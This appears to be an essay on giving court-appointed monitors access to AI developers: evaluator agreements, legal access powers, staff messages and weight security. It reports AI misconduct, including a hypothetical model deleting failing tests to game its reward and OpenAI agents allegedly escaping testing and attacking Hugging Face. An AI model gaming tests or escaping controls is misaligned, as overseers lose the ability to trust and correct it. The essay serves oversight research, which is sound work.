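Staff messages show what people knew and when. In the invented run, the model began deleting failing tests on day eight and an engineer repaired the scorer on day eleven. From the training log alone, this looks like a fault that staff fixed in three days. Messages might show that a researcher had spotted the loophole before the run began and a manager had decided to go ahead anyway, or that nobody noticed it until the morning of the repair. The rollouts and rewards would be identical in both cases, but in the first the monitor would have good reason to doubt the manager's later assurances.

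### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. In it he pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow, using the phrase "employee-like access". No court order or settlement required either company to do this, so each could decide what its own promise meant.

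Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as the company's first partner. Faculty was to test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Embedded evaluators were to have access "comparable to an employee's", which would let them watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic expected them to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments, which is close to what a monitor does. It also said that many details remained open and that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see.

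An evaluator that has other business with the company it assesses might avoid examining some things, and giving it more access wouldn't fix that. Anthropic's choice of Accenture drew attention to this problem. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter the same day asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators that, among other things, have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the evaluation work, though it would like the money to come from pooled or government funds in the long term.

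METR became the second test of Amodei's pledge. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The stated aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic argued that outsiders had to see the evidence on the public's behalf because publishing everything that bears on safety would help malicious actors or competitors. METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

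Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of Anthropic's August report five days later, but they had begun it under the older terms and expected different ones in future.

In an October 2026 proposal for assessing the alignment of any developer's unreleased models, quoted by Mother Jones, METR wrote that outsiders running independent experiments should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would typically have. That includes the training code and the company's simulation tools. This standard is more precise than Altman's phrase because it ties access to the question under study. It would also let a monitor run experiments that documents can't replace. For example, if a monitor suspected that one group of training tasks had taught the model to cheat, it could train two smaller models, one with those tasks and one without, and compare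 them.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's general list of what the organizations may receive, depending on the needs of each evaluation. The list covers checkpoints, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with the staff responsible, but the individual agreements are narrower.

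| Evaluator | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether the safeguards would detect it | In the first stage, selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems, flagged behaviors and some researchers |
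| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that existing tests may have missed | Samples of the run's checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records |
| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents and some researchers |
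| Goodfire | Models' internals during training, to find faults and improve alignment | Internal models and systems, on terms vaguer than the others' |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, so it is free to look for things OpenAI has missed. But the assessment covers only that run, while METR's October proposal envisioned a broad survey of misalignment. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

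Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the pilot's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. A monitor should publish this information too, because a list of refusals lets a judge see where the gaps are.

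The terms are strictest about staff. Transluce and Apollo may interview only people on a list that OpenAI approves. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. That rule would discourage the employees a monitor most wants to hear from, those who have noticed a problem and don't want a manager to know who reported it. Apollo can publish what it learns informally from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

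Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none of them can read OpenAI's Slack. She pointed out that an employee would find it strange to have no Slack access and to be allowed to discuss company business only with colleagues on a list.

Several other critics think the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. Mikita Balesni, dismissed at the same time, recalled hearing evaluators bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was happening after Altman had promised far more, nobody had a good answer. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI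 follows its own safety practices and commitments, though he is glad the work is happening and thinks OpenAI chose good partners.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the program, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their importance to the main safety claims.

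The point about standards is true, and Anthropic had said the same in September. It explains why a first agreement might be cautious or untidy, but not why OpenAI promised employee-like access and then offered access that one of its partners says isn't comparable. The promise to deepen access is easier to believe because part of it is already specific. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, though the details are not final. It would cover more models and include information on how test results inform release decisions, so an outsider could examine a release decision as well as the tests behind it.

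The November terms are useful to a monitor mostly as a list of clauses to change. The developer should not choose whom the monitor interviews, and employees who approach the monitor informally should not have to wait for permission to talk.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Whether the dismissals were related to that work is disputed.

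Two of the safety researchers OpenAI fired say the company objected to their communication with outside safety organizations. In Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his complaint that he was told this only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies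 sharing any.

OpenAI says that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. According to its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, a thorough investigation found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter. The company said that it forgives good-faith mistakes, has never fired anyone for raising concerns, and remained committed to outside assessors. It gave no further details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

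The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have found a serious leak that it can't describe without making matters worse, which could explain why it has said so little. It may also have used a vague rule to get rid of people who were too open with outsiders. The three researchers know what OpenAI told them but may not know everything it found.

The effect on their former colleagues depends less on what actually happened than on what those colleagues know. They know that three people who worked with outside safety groups have lost their jobs, but not which act led to this. A careful employee would therefore say less to outsiders. The researchers warned of this chilling effect in their letter, and it is plausible on either account, though nobody has measured it.

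A court could remove much of the uncertainty with a rule that any employee may tell the monitor anything relevant to its task without breaching company policy. The monitor would have its own duty of confidentiality, so telling it something would not make the information public. The developer could still dismiss someone who sent the same material to a competitor or a journalist. If it dismissed an employee who had recently spoken to the monitor, it would have to show the monitor its reasons.

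### The argument for reading messages

Slack is the part of employee-level access that OpenAI's agreements leave out altogether, and it is also the hardest part to justify. The case for it has four premises:

1. Some of the claims that a monitor must check are about what staff knew, or about whether they recorded everything they found.
2. The developer prepares its formal records knowing that outsiders may read them, so the records can leave out what is embarrassing.
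3. Staff who discuss their work in messages will sometimes mention what the records omit.
4. Interviews can't fully replace those messages, because people forget, protect themselves and answer only the questions put to them.

If all four hold, a monitor without any access to messages will miss some false claims that it could have caught.

Testing a model cannot show whether any *known* serious incident remains unexplained, because that depends on what people know. Someone could fairly object that what people know is irrelevant to safety, since a model that can break out of its test environment is equally dangerous whether or not an engineer wrote a worried message about it. The engineer may also have been wrong or joking. For decisions about training and release, then, a message is usually only a lead. The monitor would use it to find the rollout, the failed test or the missing incident report,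 and would base its conclusion on those.

The second premise can hold even if staff are honest. Staff naturally tidy up reports they write for outsiders, and a doubt that three people shared in a chat may never reach the final draft.

The third premise is the most vulnerable, because staff may stop writing candidly once they know that a monitor is reading. They could discuss sensitive matters in person or on calls instead. The monitor would then see less, and the developer might become less safe too, since a spoken warning can reach fewer colleagues than a written one. This is a serious drawback, but it doesn't apply to messages that staff wrote before anyone expected a monitor. Those may be the most valuable messages, because a monitor arrives after a failure and needs to find out how it happened. An order should therefore require the developer to preserve existing messages and switch off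 automatic deletion from the first day.

Staff would be less candid in later messages, but probably not completely guarded, because hundreds of people can't run a ten-week training run without writing to each other. Their candor also depends on who else learns what they wrote. Staff who criticize a manager may worry less about the monitor reading it than about the manager seeing it in the monitor's report, so the monitor should leave out names unless a finding depends on them.

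Privacy is a separate objection, and it holds even if monitoring doesn't change how employees write. People use work accounts to discuss illnesses, divorces, salaries and each other. None of this helps a monitor judge a training run, and the employees did not agree to the settlement that brought the monitor in. Messages can also expose a colleague who has raised concerns in confidence. Messages with the company's lawyers need separate handling because legal privilege may protect them.

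The fourth premise is a matter of degree. A good interviewer who had plenty of time, and was talking to staff who were not afraid, would need their messages much less. After the dismissals, a monitor at OpenAI could not count on staff being unafraid.

### Targeted search or open reading

A monitor could read messages through targeted search or open reading. In a targeted search, it names a subject, a group of people and a range of dates, and sees only the messages that match. In open reading, it browses the channels as an employee would, without having to say what it is looking for.

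An AI model can process staff messages with little computing, so their volume is less of an obstacle than it sounds. If the invented developer has 2,000 employees who each send 50 messages a day, they would write 5 million over the 50 working days of the training run. A person who spent five seconds on each message would need almost 7,000 hours. An AI model with 100 billion parameters would need only about 35 accelerator-hours if the average message is 50 tokens long.

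The trouble starts with the model's mistakes. Even a much better reader than the agents that analysed the Hugging Face transcripts would struggle when so few of the messages matter. Suppose that 500 of the 5 million are relevant, that the model finds 90% of those it reads, and that it wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Suppose also that the 100 people closest to the run wrote 400 of the 500. The monitor could have the model read everything, or only what those 100 people wrote:

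| | All 2,000 employees | The 100 closest to the run |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 5,000,000 | 250,000 |
| Relevant messages flagged | 450 | 360 |
| Irrelevant messages flagged | About 50,000 | About 2,500 |
| Share of flagged messages that are relevant | Under 1% | About 13% |
| Time to check the flags at a minute each | About 840 hours | About 48 hours |

On these figures, the narrower search finds four-fifths as many relevant messages with about a seventeenth of the work, and it avoids searching 1,900 people's conversations. This is a strong reason to start with a targeted search.

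The narrower search cannot find the 100 relevant messages that other people wrote, and those may be the important ones. A security engineer who noticed strange network traffic, for example, might not be on a list of people close to the run. Sampling the remaining messages at random would not help much, because a sample of 3,000 would have only about a 6% chance of including any of the 100. A sample that size could show that the search had missed a very large number of messages, but not that it had missed a few.

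Search terms have a similar weakness, because staff give problems nicknames or refer to "the thing from Tuesday", and nobody can search for a nickname they have never heard. Von Arx argues for interviews because employees can show outsiders what they have missed, and the same reasoning applies here. A monitor that had read a team's shared channel for two weeks would know the nicknames and write better searches.

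The best arrangement is probably to let the monitor freely read the shared channels where staff discuss training, testing, incidents and releases, and to limit it to targeted searches of private messages. Many colleagues can already see the shared channels, so the loss of privacy there is small. Each search of private messages would need a written reason, such as an incident that two records describe differently. The same rule would apply to executives' private messages, although this would give the monitor more access than any ordinary employee has.

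The monitor should run the searches itself. If the developer's staff ran them, they would choose what counted as a match, and the monitor would again be judging only what they had selected. They would also learn from each search what the monitor suspected. The system could keep a sealed record of every search, so that a judge could later check whether the monitor had searched for details of someone's private life.

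## The legal right to demand access

A monitor's right to access comes from the document that appoints it. In a deferred prosecution agreement or a civil settlement, the company agrees to give the monitor access. A plea agreement can include the same promise. After a trial, a judge can order access in an injunction and hold the company in contempt if it defies the order.

### The access clause in a Justice Department agreement

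Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, signed a deferred prosecution agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice in 2019 to settle charges of foreign bribery. An attachment sets out the monitor's powers in language the department has used in many such agreements. Ericsson had to give the monitor access to "all information, documents, records, facilities, and employees" that the monitor reasonably requested and that fell within its mandate.

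"Information, documents, records" is broad enough to cover training logs, code and staff messages. It probably covers weights too, but a developer could argue that the right to see information doesn't include running experiments on it. Fine-tuning a model also takes accelerators and engineers, which the clause doesn't mention. An order for an AI monitor should therefore list the models, the kinds of experiment and the computing time that the developer must provide.

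The term "facilities" would allow the monitor into a data center but might not allow it to attach a power meter. "Employees" covers only current ones. Ericsson promised only its best efforts to provide access to former employees, suppliers, agents and consultants. At an AI developer, that weaker promise would apply to fired researchers and to cloud companies that hold records of rented accelerators. A developer can't force former employees to talk, but an order could require it to release them from any confidentiality agreement that prevents them from doing so.

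The mandate is the most important limit. Ericsson's monitor was to assess compliance with the agreement and the company's controls against corruption, to reduce the risk of further misconduct. Under the agreement, the monitor was not meant to conduct its own inquiry into the events behind the case. That makes sense when prosecutors have already investigated a bribe, but it would be a bad term to copy for AI, because the evidence of what caused an incident may be in months-old training records that no prosecutor has read, and the same cause may still be affecting the current model.

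Ericsson could seek to withhold material that was privileged, or that it reasonably believed it could not lawfully hand over. It then had to try to resolve the matter to the monitor's satisfaction. If that failed, the monitor could require Ericsson to notify prosecutors in writing, with a general description of the material and the legal basis for withholding it. The prosecutors would consider whether to request the material themselves. They also had sole discretion to decide whether Ericsson had breached the agreement.

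So the monitor could complain but had no power to compel access. The threat behind a complaint was still real. In 2021 the department told Ericsson that it had breached the agreement by failing to give the prosecutors themselves certain documents and facts, and in 2023 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $206 million. That is a strong reason to cooperate, but about 17 months passed between the notice and the plea, much longer than the ten weeks of the hypothetical training run.

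### How Apple fought its monitor

The best-known dispute over a monitor's scope began in 2013, when Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books. The government wanted an external monitor for ten years, according to an opinion of the Southern District of New York (2014). Cote set the term at two years and appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to review Apple's antitrust policies and training.

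Bromwich wanted to get to know the company early, and he soon asked to meet senior executives and board members, some of whom had little to do with e-books. Apple objected to the timing because it thought there was nothing to review until it had written its new policies. In a letter to him, filed in *United States of America v. Apple, Inc. et al*, it pointed out that his review was not to begin until 90 days after his appointment and that Cote had wanted the injunction to "rest as lightly as possible on the way Apple runs its business."

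The letter also objected to the financial terms. Bromwich proposed to charge $1,265 an hour and ran up $138,432 in fees in his first two weeks, as Courthouse News reported. That is about 109 hours at his own rate, though his colleagues charged slightly less. Apple later asked the courts to suspend the monitorship and to disqualify Bromwich.

In February 2014, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, refused to suspend Bromwich's work while Apple appealed. Constantine Cannon's *Apple Gets Half A Loaf Of Bread In "Losing" Appellate Challenge*, a law firm commentary, explains that the court's short order still limited the documents and interviews he could demand. The court adopted a narrow reading of the injunction, offered by the government's own lawyers, under which Bromwich could request only documents relevant to his task and interview people only on subjects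 relevant to it. His task was to assess whether Apple had a sensible compliance program and taught it to its staff, not to investigate whether those staff were obeying antitrust law.

The main ruling came in May 2015, in an opinion by Judge Dennis Jacobs. Apple had argued that Cote enlarged the monitor's role after issuing the injunction, and that Bromwich should be removed. According to FindLaw's *US v. Apple Inc* (2015), the court held that Cote had not abused her discretion by keeping him, given the record before it. It also held that even if she had changed the terms, those now in force were the ones set out in the February reading.

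Jacobs wrote that some of Apple's allegations about Bromwich's conduct "give pause", and that one of Bromwich's court submissions suggested "the opposite of best practice for a court-appointed monitor". But an appeals court defers to the trial judge on such questions, the record was limited, and Jacobs thought the arrangement gave Apple enough ways to raise its complaints without an appeal.

Apple failed to remove its monitor, but it obtained an interpretation of his powers that let him examine its policies and not its conduct. An AI monitor with equivalent powers would be allowed to read the developer's testing plan but not to check whether anyone followed it.

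The delay matters as much as the result. Bromwich was appointed about four months before the February order and more than 19 months before the final ruling. He could keep working in the meantime because no court suspended him for long. But if a developer withheld a disputed file for four months, the ten-week run would be over before the monitor received it.

### Whether "safety testing" covers training data and release dates

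Suppose a settlement lets a monitor see "all records relating to safety testing" at an AI developer. The monitor asks for the list of pre-training data and for messages about the release date. The developer refuses both requests, saying that one team collected the data a year before anyone tested the model and that the release date is a commercial matter.

The monitor has a good reason to demand access to at least some of the training data. If the data contained the questions from a safety test, or papers describing how the test works, the model's score would be unreliable. This justifies searching the data for such material, but it doesn't obviously justify handing over the full list of what the data contains, which a competitor would want.

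Messages about the release date are harder to classify. "We ship on the 14th whatever the red team finds" is plainly about safety testing, since a red team attacks a product to find its weaknesses. "Marketing wants the 14th" doesn't mention testing, but if the testers had asked for three weeks and got one, it might explain why. A relevance test therefore favours the developer if its own staff sort the messages first.

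A broader mandate settles most of this. The table shows how three possible mandates would probably apply to the two requests.

| What the monitor must do | List of pre-training data | Messages about the release date |
|---|---|---|
| Review the developer's policies on safety testing and how it teaches them to staff | Outside the mandate | Outside the mandate |
| Check whether the developer did the safety testing it promised | Included where the data could affect a test result | Included where they concern the time, staff or results of testing |
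| Judge whether training should continue and whether the model is fit for release | Included | Included, apart from purely commercial details |

The first row applies the Apple mandate to a new industry. Only the third fits a safety monitor's job, and a court is unlikely to read it into a clause that mentions only testing. The February 2014 order suggests that a judge will use the monitor's task to set the limits of a general grant of access, so listing records in the clause can't make up for a narrow task.

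The drafters could still list the disputed records by name, which takes little effort and prevents some arguments. They should also name every company in the developer's group. A subpoena to OpenAI from the Alabama Attorney General (2026) begins by defining "OpenAI" to include several related entities. Without such a definition, a developer could answer that the company bound by the order doesn't hold the weights or employ the researchers.

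During a dispute, the monitor could see the material at once, on the developer's machines, while a judge decides whether it may use or copy it. This would prevent delay but could not undo an unjustified look. Alternatively, a special master could read the disputed records privately and rule within two or three working days. For the few records that bear directly on whether a run is safe, the order could require the developer to pause the run if it withholds them. Delay would then cost the developer money instead of helping it. On the invented cluster of 50,000 accelerators, at the assumed price of $2 per accelerator per hour, each idle day would waste $2.4 million.

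A developer could reasonably object that a monitor might use that last rule to extract records it had no right to, since few companies would spend millions of dollars to withhold them on principle. The rule would therefore have to be limited to a short list of records agreed in advance, such as rollouts from the current run and alerts from the monitoring system.

### Powers that come from statute

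The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission two powers to demand access from providers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. Providers that breach their duties have been liable to fines under this part of the law since 2 August 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. The Commission's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, in which they can agree on what is needed.

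Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. It can do so when the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks, which are risks from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU market. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access through an API, the interface that other programs use to send queries to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Like a request for information, a request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, but it must also give reasons.

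An API alone could mean black-box access. The wording after the reference to APIs is more promising for an evaluator who wants to study activations or fine-tune the model, because source code is only an example of what the Commission may request. But Article 92 doesn't mention weights, gradients or fine-tuning, and a provider could dispute whether a particular tool is "appropriate". The argument would resemble Apple's, but it would concern the method of access as well as the subject.

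The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to answer a request or give access. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Act also lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a corporate monitor has no comparable power.

The monitor's standard clause is wider in other respects. Neither article mentions interviews with employees or visits to the developer's premises, and neither gives the Commission continuous access. The official has to know enough to write a specific request, whereas a monitor who works inside the company can hear about a problem and ask for the file the next day.

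The Act also applies less clearly to training and internal use than to released models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can pose systemic risk, and the invented model used 1.2 × 10²⁶, twelve times that figure. The provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would cross the threshold. But the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a developer that kept a model for its own researchers could argue that this exclusion applies. An order could instead name the model and give a monitor access to it.

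Illinois SB 315 relies on auditors instead of officials. Under any audit law, an auditor's power to demand access depends on whether the developer must open its records or must only undergo an audit. If it must only undergo an audit, the developer could comply by showing the auditor whatever it chose.

American attorneys general have a more general tool, the investigative subpoena. Alabama's was part of an investigation under the state's deceptive trade practices law, and it ordered OpenAI to produce documents, records and responses on a set date. A subpoena can be very broad, but the company still does the searching. If the company provides too little, the state has to go to court to get more, often without knowing what is missing.

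### California's suit against OpenAI

California says this happened to its own investigation of OpenAI. The state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "on information and belief", which means the state believes them but has not yet proved them. No court has ruled on any of them.

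The complaint alleges that OpenAI developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that the company obstructed the investigation by refusing to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents" it knew of. The state claims that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with some publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described selected incidents in general terms.

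OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to share information with the attorney general's office. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

If the state's account is accurate, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, who had no power to compel access, saw more of the evidence than a state with subpoenas did. They read the agents' transcripts and interviewed staff. But OpenAI had chosen to let them in, while a subpoena comes from an opponent who may use the answers in court, and a company has good legal reasons to tell that opponent as little as it can. A monitor can compel access, as the state can, but like the investigators it is not supposed to be building a case.

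According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that reached a forbidden website once and a swarm that broke into another company might each count as one incident. A monitor with access to the underlying transcripts could tell them apart.

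Subpoenas are also too slow for decisions about training. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports that the state served a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply". (IBTimes UK dates the subpoena to October.) According to the same summary, OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models ended on 1 October, so even a prompt and complete answer would have arrived too late to inform the decision to resume. A monitor already inside the company could have asked that week which safeguards had changed and whether anyone had tested them.

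The state brings two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, which means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. It wants injunctions, an end to the alleged nuisance, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to implement monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Those systems would watch AI agents, but none of these accounts of the relief includes an independent monitor.

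A monitor could still be appointed later. In the Apple case, the government included the external monitor in the injunction it proposed after winning at trial. California could do the same, and its request for "other equitable relief" leaves room for measures it has not specified. OpenAI could also accept a monitor in a settlement. The Second Circuit's decision would not bind a California state court, though a judge there might find its reasoning persuasive.

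Such a monitor's access would depend heavily on which claims the state won. The complaint focuses on development and testing. In it, the state acknowledges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its publicly released models, but accuses the company of deliberately omitting or removing them during experiments and training. An injunction based on those allegations would give a monitor a strong claim to records of test environments, network restrictions and the oversight of agents. The monitor would have a weaker claim to messages about a release date, unless the state also proved that OpenAI had misled customers about the safety of its products.

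## Protecting model weights while a monitor works

A developer that loses the argument over a monitor's legal powers can still object on security grounds. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model unmonitored and without the developer's filters, so a company might tell a judge that no outsider should have access to them.

### Whether a monitor makes theft more likely

The objection has three premises:

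1. A monitor adds people and machines that can reach the weights.
2. Thieves would find those people and machines easier to compromise than the developer's own.
3. Nobody can undo the theft of a model.

The developer concludes that the court should give the monitor as little access as possible.

The first premise is true if the monitor has custody of the weights. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists the leak as a case of accidental exposure. But Meta had sent out copies, and a monitor doesn't need one. If the monitor runs its experiments on the developer's machines, more people have access to the weights,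 but the weights aren't stored anywhere new.

A few more people may not matter much. Suppose that 200 employees of the invented developer can reach the weights, and that attackers have a 0.1% chance each year of bribing or hacking any one of them. The chance that they succeed with at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

Six equally careful outsiders would raise this to 18.6%, or to about 23% if they were ten times as easy to compromise. The developer's case therefore depends mostly on the second premise.

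The third premise is true of weights but not of everything a monitor would hold. Someone who steals the weights can keep using them indefinitely, whereas a monitor's stolen password gives access to the model only until the developer cancels it. Hidden marks in the weights might at least let the developer find out where a stolen copy came from. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested such marks and found that they took few resources and were reasonably robust. They could help catch a thief but would not get the model back.

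### METR's two security incidents

METR, which has probably worked inside more frontier developers than any other evaluator, is a good test of the second premise. In February 2026, it described how it protects what developers tell it (METR, 2026). It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about it, can query it or can see its output, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda" even among themselves. Most services accept logins only from approved devices, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. METR also warns staff about sensitive names in calendar entries, which appear on the displays outside meeting rooms, and about telling people that METR *doesn't* have access to something, because that narrows down what it does have.

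The first of two incidents that METR (2026) later disclosed happened a month after that description. A researcher had put an AI agent on a personal cloud server, behind a login page that AI had largely written. A fault in the page turned off the login without warning. An attacker found the server, asked the agent for its API key (the code that lets a program query a developer's models) and used the key for three weeks, running up about $600,000 in usage. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use a lot of computing and often produce odd errors. It also received no bill, since the developer had donated the credits.

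In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to search for weaknesses. During the same period, METR had accidentally left one of its databases open to queries from the internet, and a bug could have exposed unpublished results. Some material from private models or hidden chains of thought had got into the database, which should have held nothing sensitive. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had probed the affected page, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug.

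METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident. Its internal barriers worked in March, when the compromised researcher had access only to public models. They partly failed in May, when sensitive data was in the wrong place and luck may have helped protect it. METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public services from its internal ones and added spending alerts where it could.

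These incidents give the second premise some support. Hackers seem to see evaluators as a way to reach frontier models, and a careful evaluator made basic mistakes. But none of the mistakes exposed weights, and developers have had security failures too. OpenAI's agents compromised some of the company's internal systems in July, and in 2025 U.S. prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the hardware and software of its AI data centers.

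A court can address much of this risk in its order. Hurel and colleagues recommend a security assessment of evaluators before they get access, and login details that expire automatically. The order should also plan for an attack on the monitor itself. In May, METR shut off its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. A monitor that had to shut off access for two weeks would miss a fifth of the hypothetical ten-week training run, unless it could keep working on the developer's premises.

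### Stolen weights and leaked methods

METR puts information about architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents in a more sensitive category than access to unreleased models. This suggests that a developer needs to protect more than its weights. A competitor that learned how a developer trained its model could build a similar one without stealing the weights.

Hurel and colleagues call this "capability reconstruction" and distinguish it from model theft, in which an attacker gets a working copy. They count distillation (training a new model on large numbers of another model's outputs) as theft. The table gives part of their access-risk matrix, which rates how much each kind of access contributes to each danger. "High" means that the attack would be much harder without that access.

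| Access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Low | Low |
| Reading its internals | High | Medium | High |
| Changing its internals, including by fine-tuning | Medium | Not rated | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | High |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium |

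The ratings imply that a monitor with no access to the weights could still create a serious risk by holding the training records, which it needs to find out what the developer rewarded. Protecting the weights would not reduce that risk.

Hurel and colleagues consider the power to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, although they rate its theft risk as only medium. Someone with that power could plant a backdoor or remove safeguards. Fine-tuning, one of the most useful tools a monitor can have, also changes a model's internals, but the monitor can do it on a separate copy instead of the version that customers or staff use. The copy can stay on the developer's machines, and the developer can delete it when both sides have finished with it.

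The matrix is a guide to where controls should go, not a measurement. It came out of three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. They considered evaluators and independent researchers but not regulators or law enforcement, so a monitor with a court's authority is somewhat outside their scope.

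### What security level the developer has reached

The added risk from a monitor also depends on how well the developer protects the weights already. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attacks;
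- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders;
- SL4: standard operations by the most capable state hacking organisations;
- SL5: those organisations' highest-priority operations.

The scale is now partly out of date. The hackers who targeted METR used agents to do work that once took skilled people, so defences that would have kept out a given type of criminal in 2024 may not do so today.

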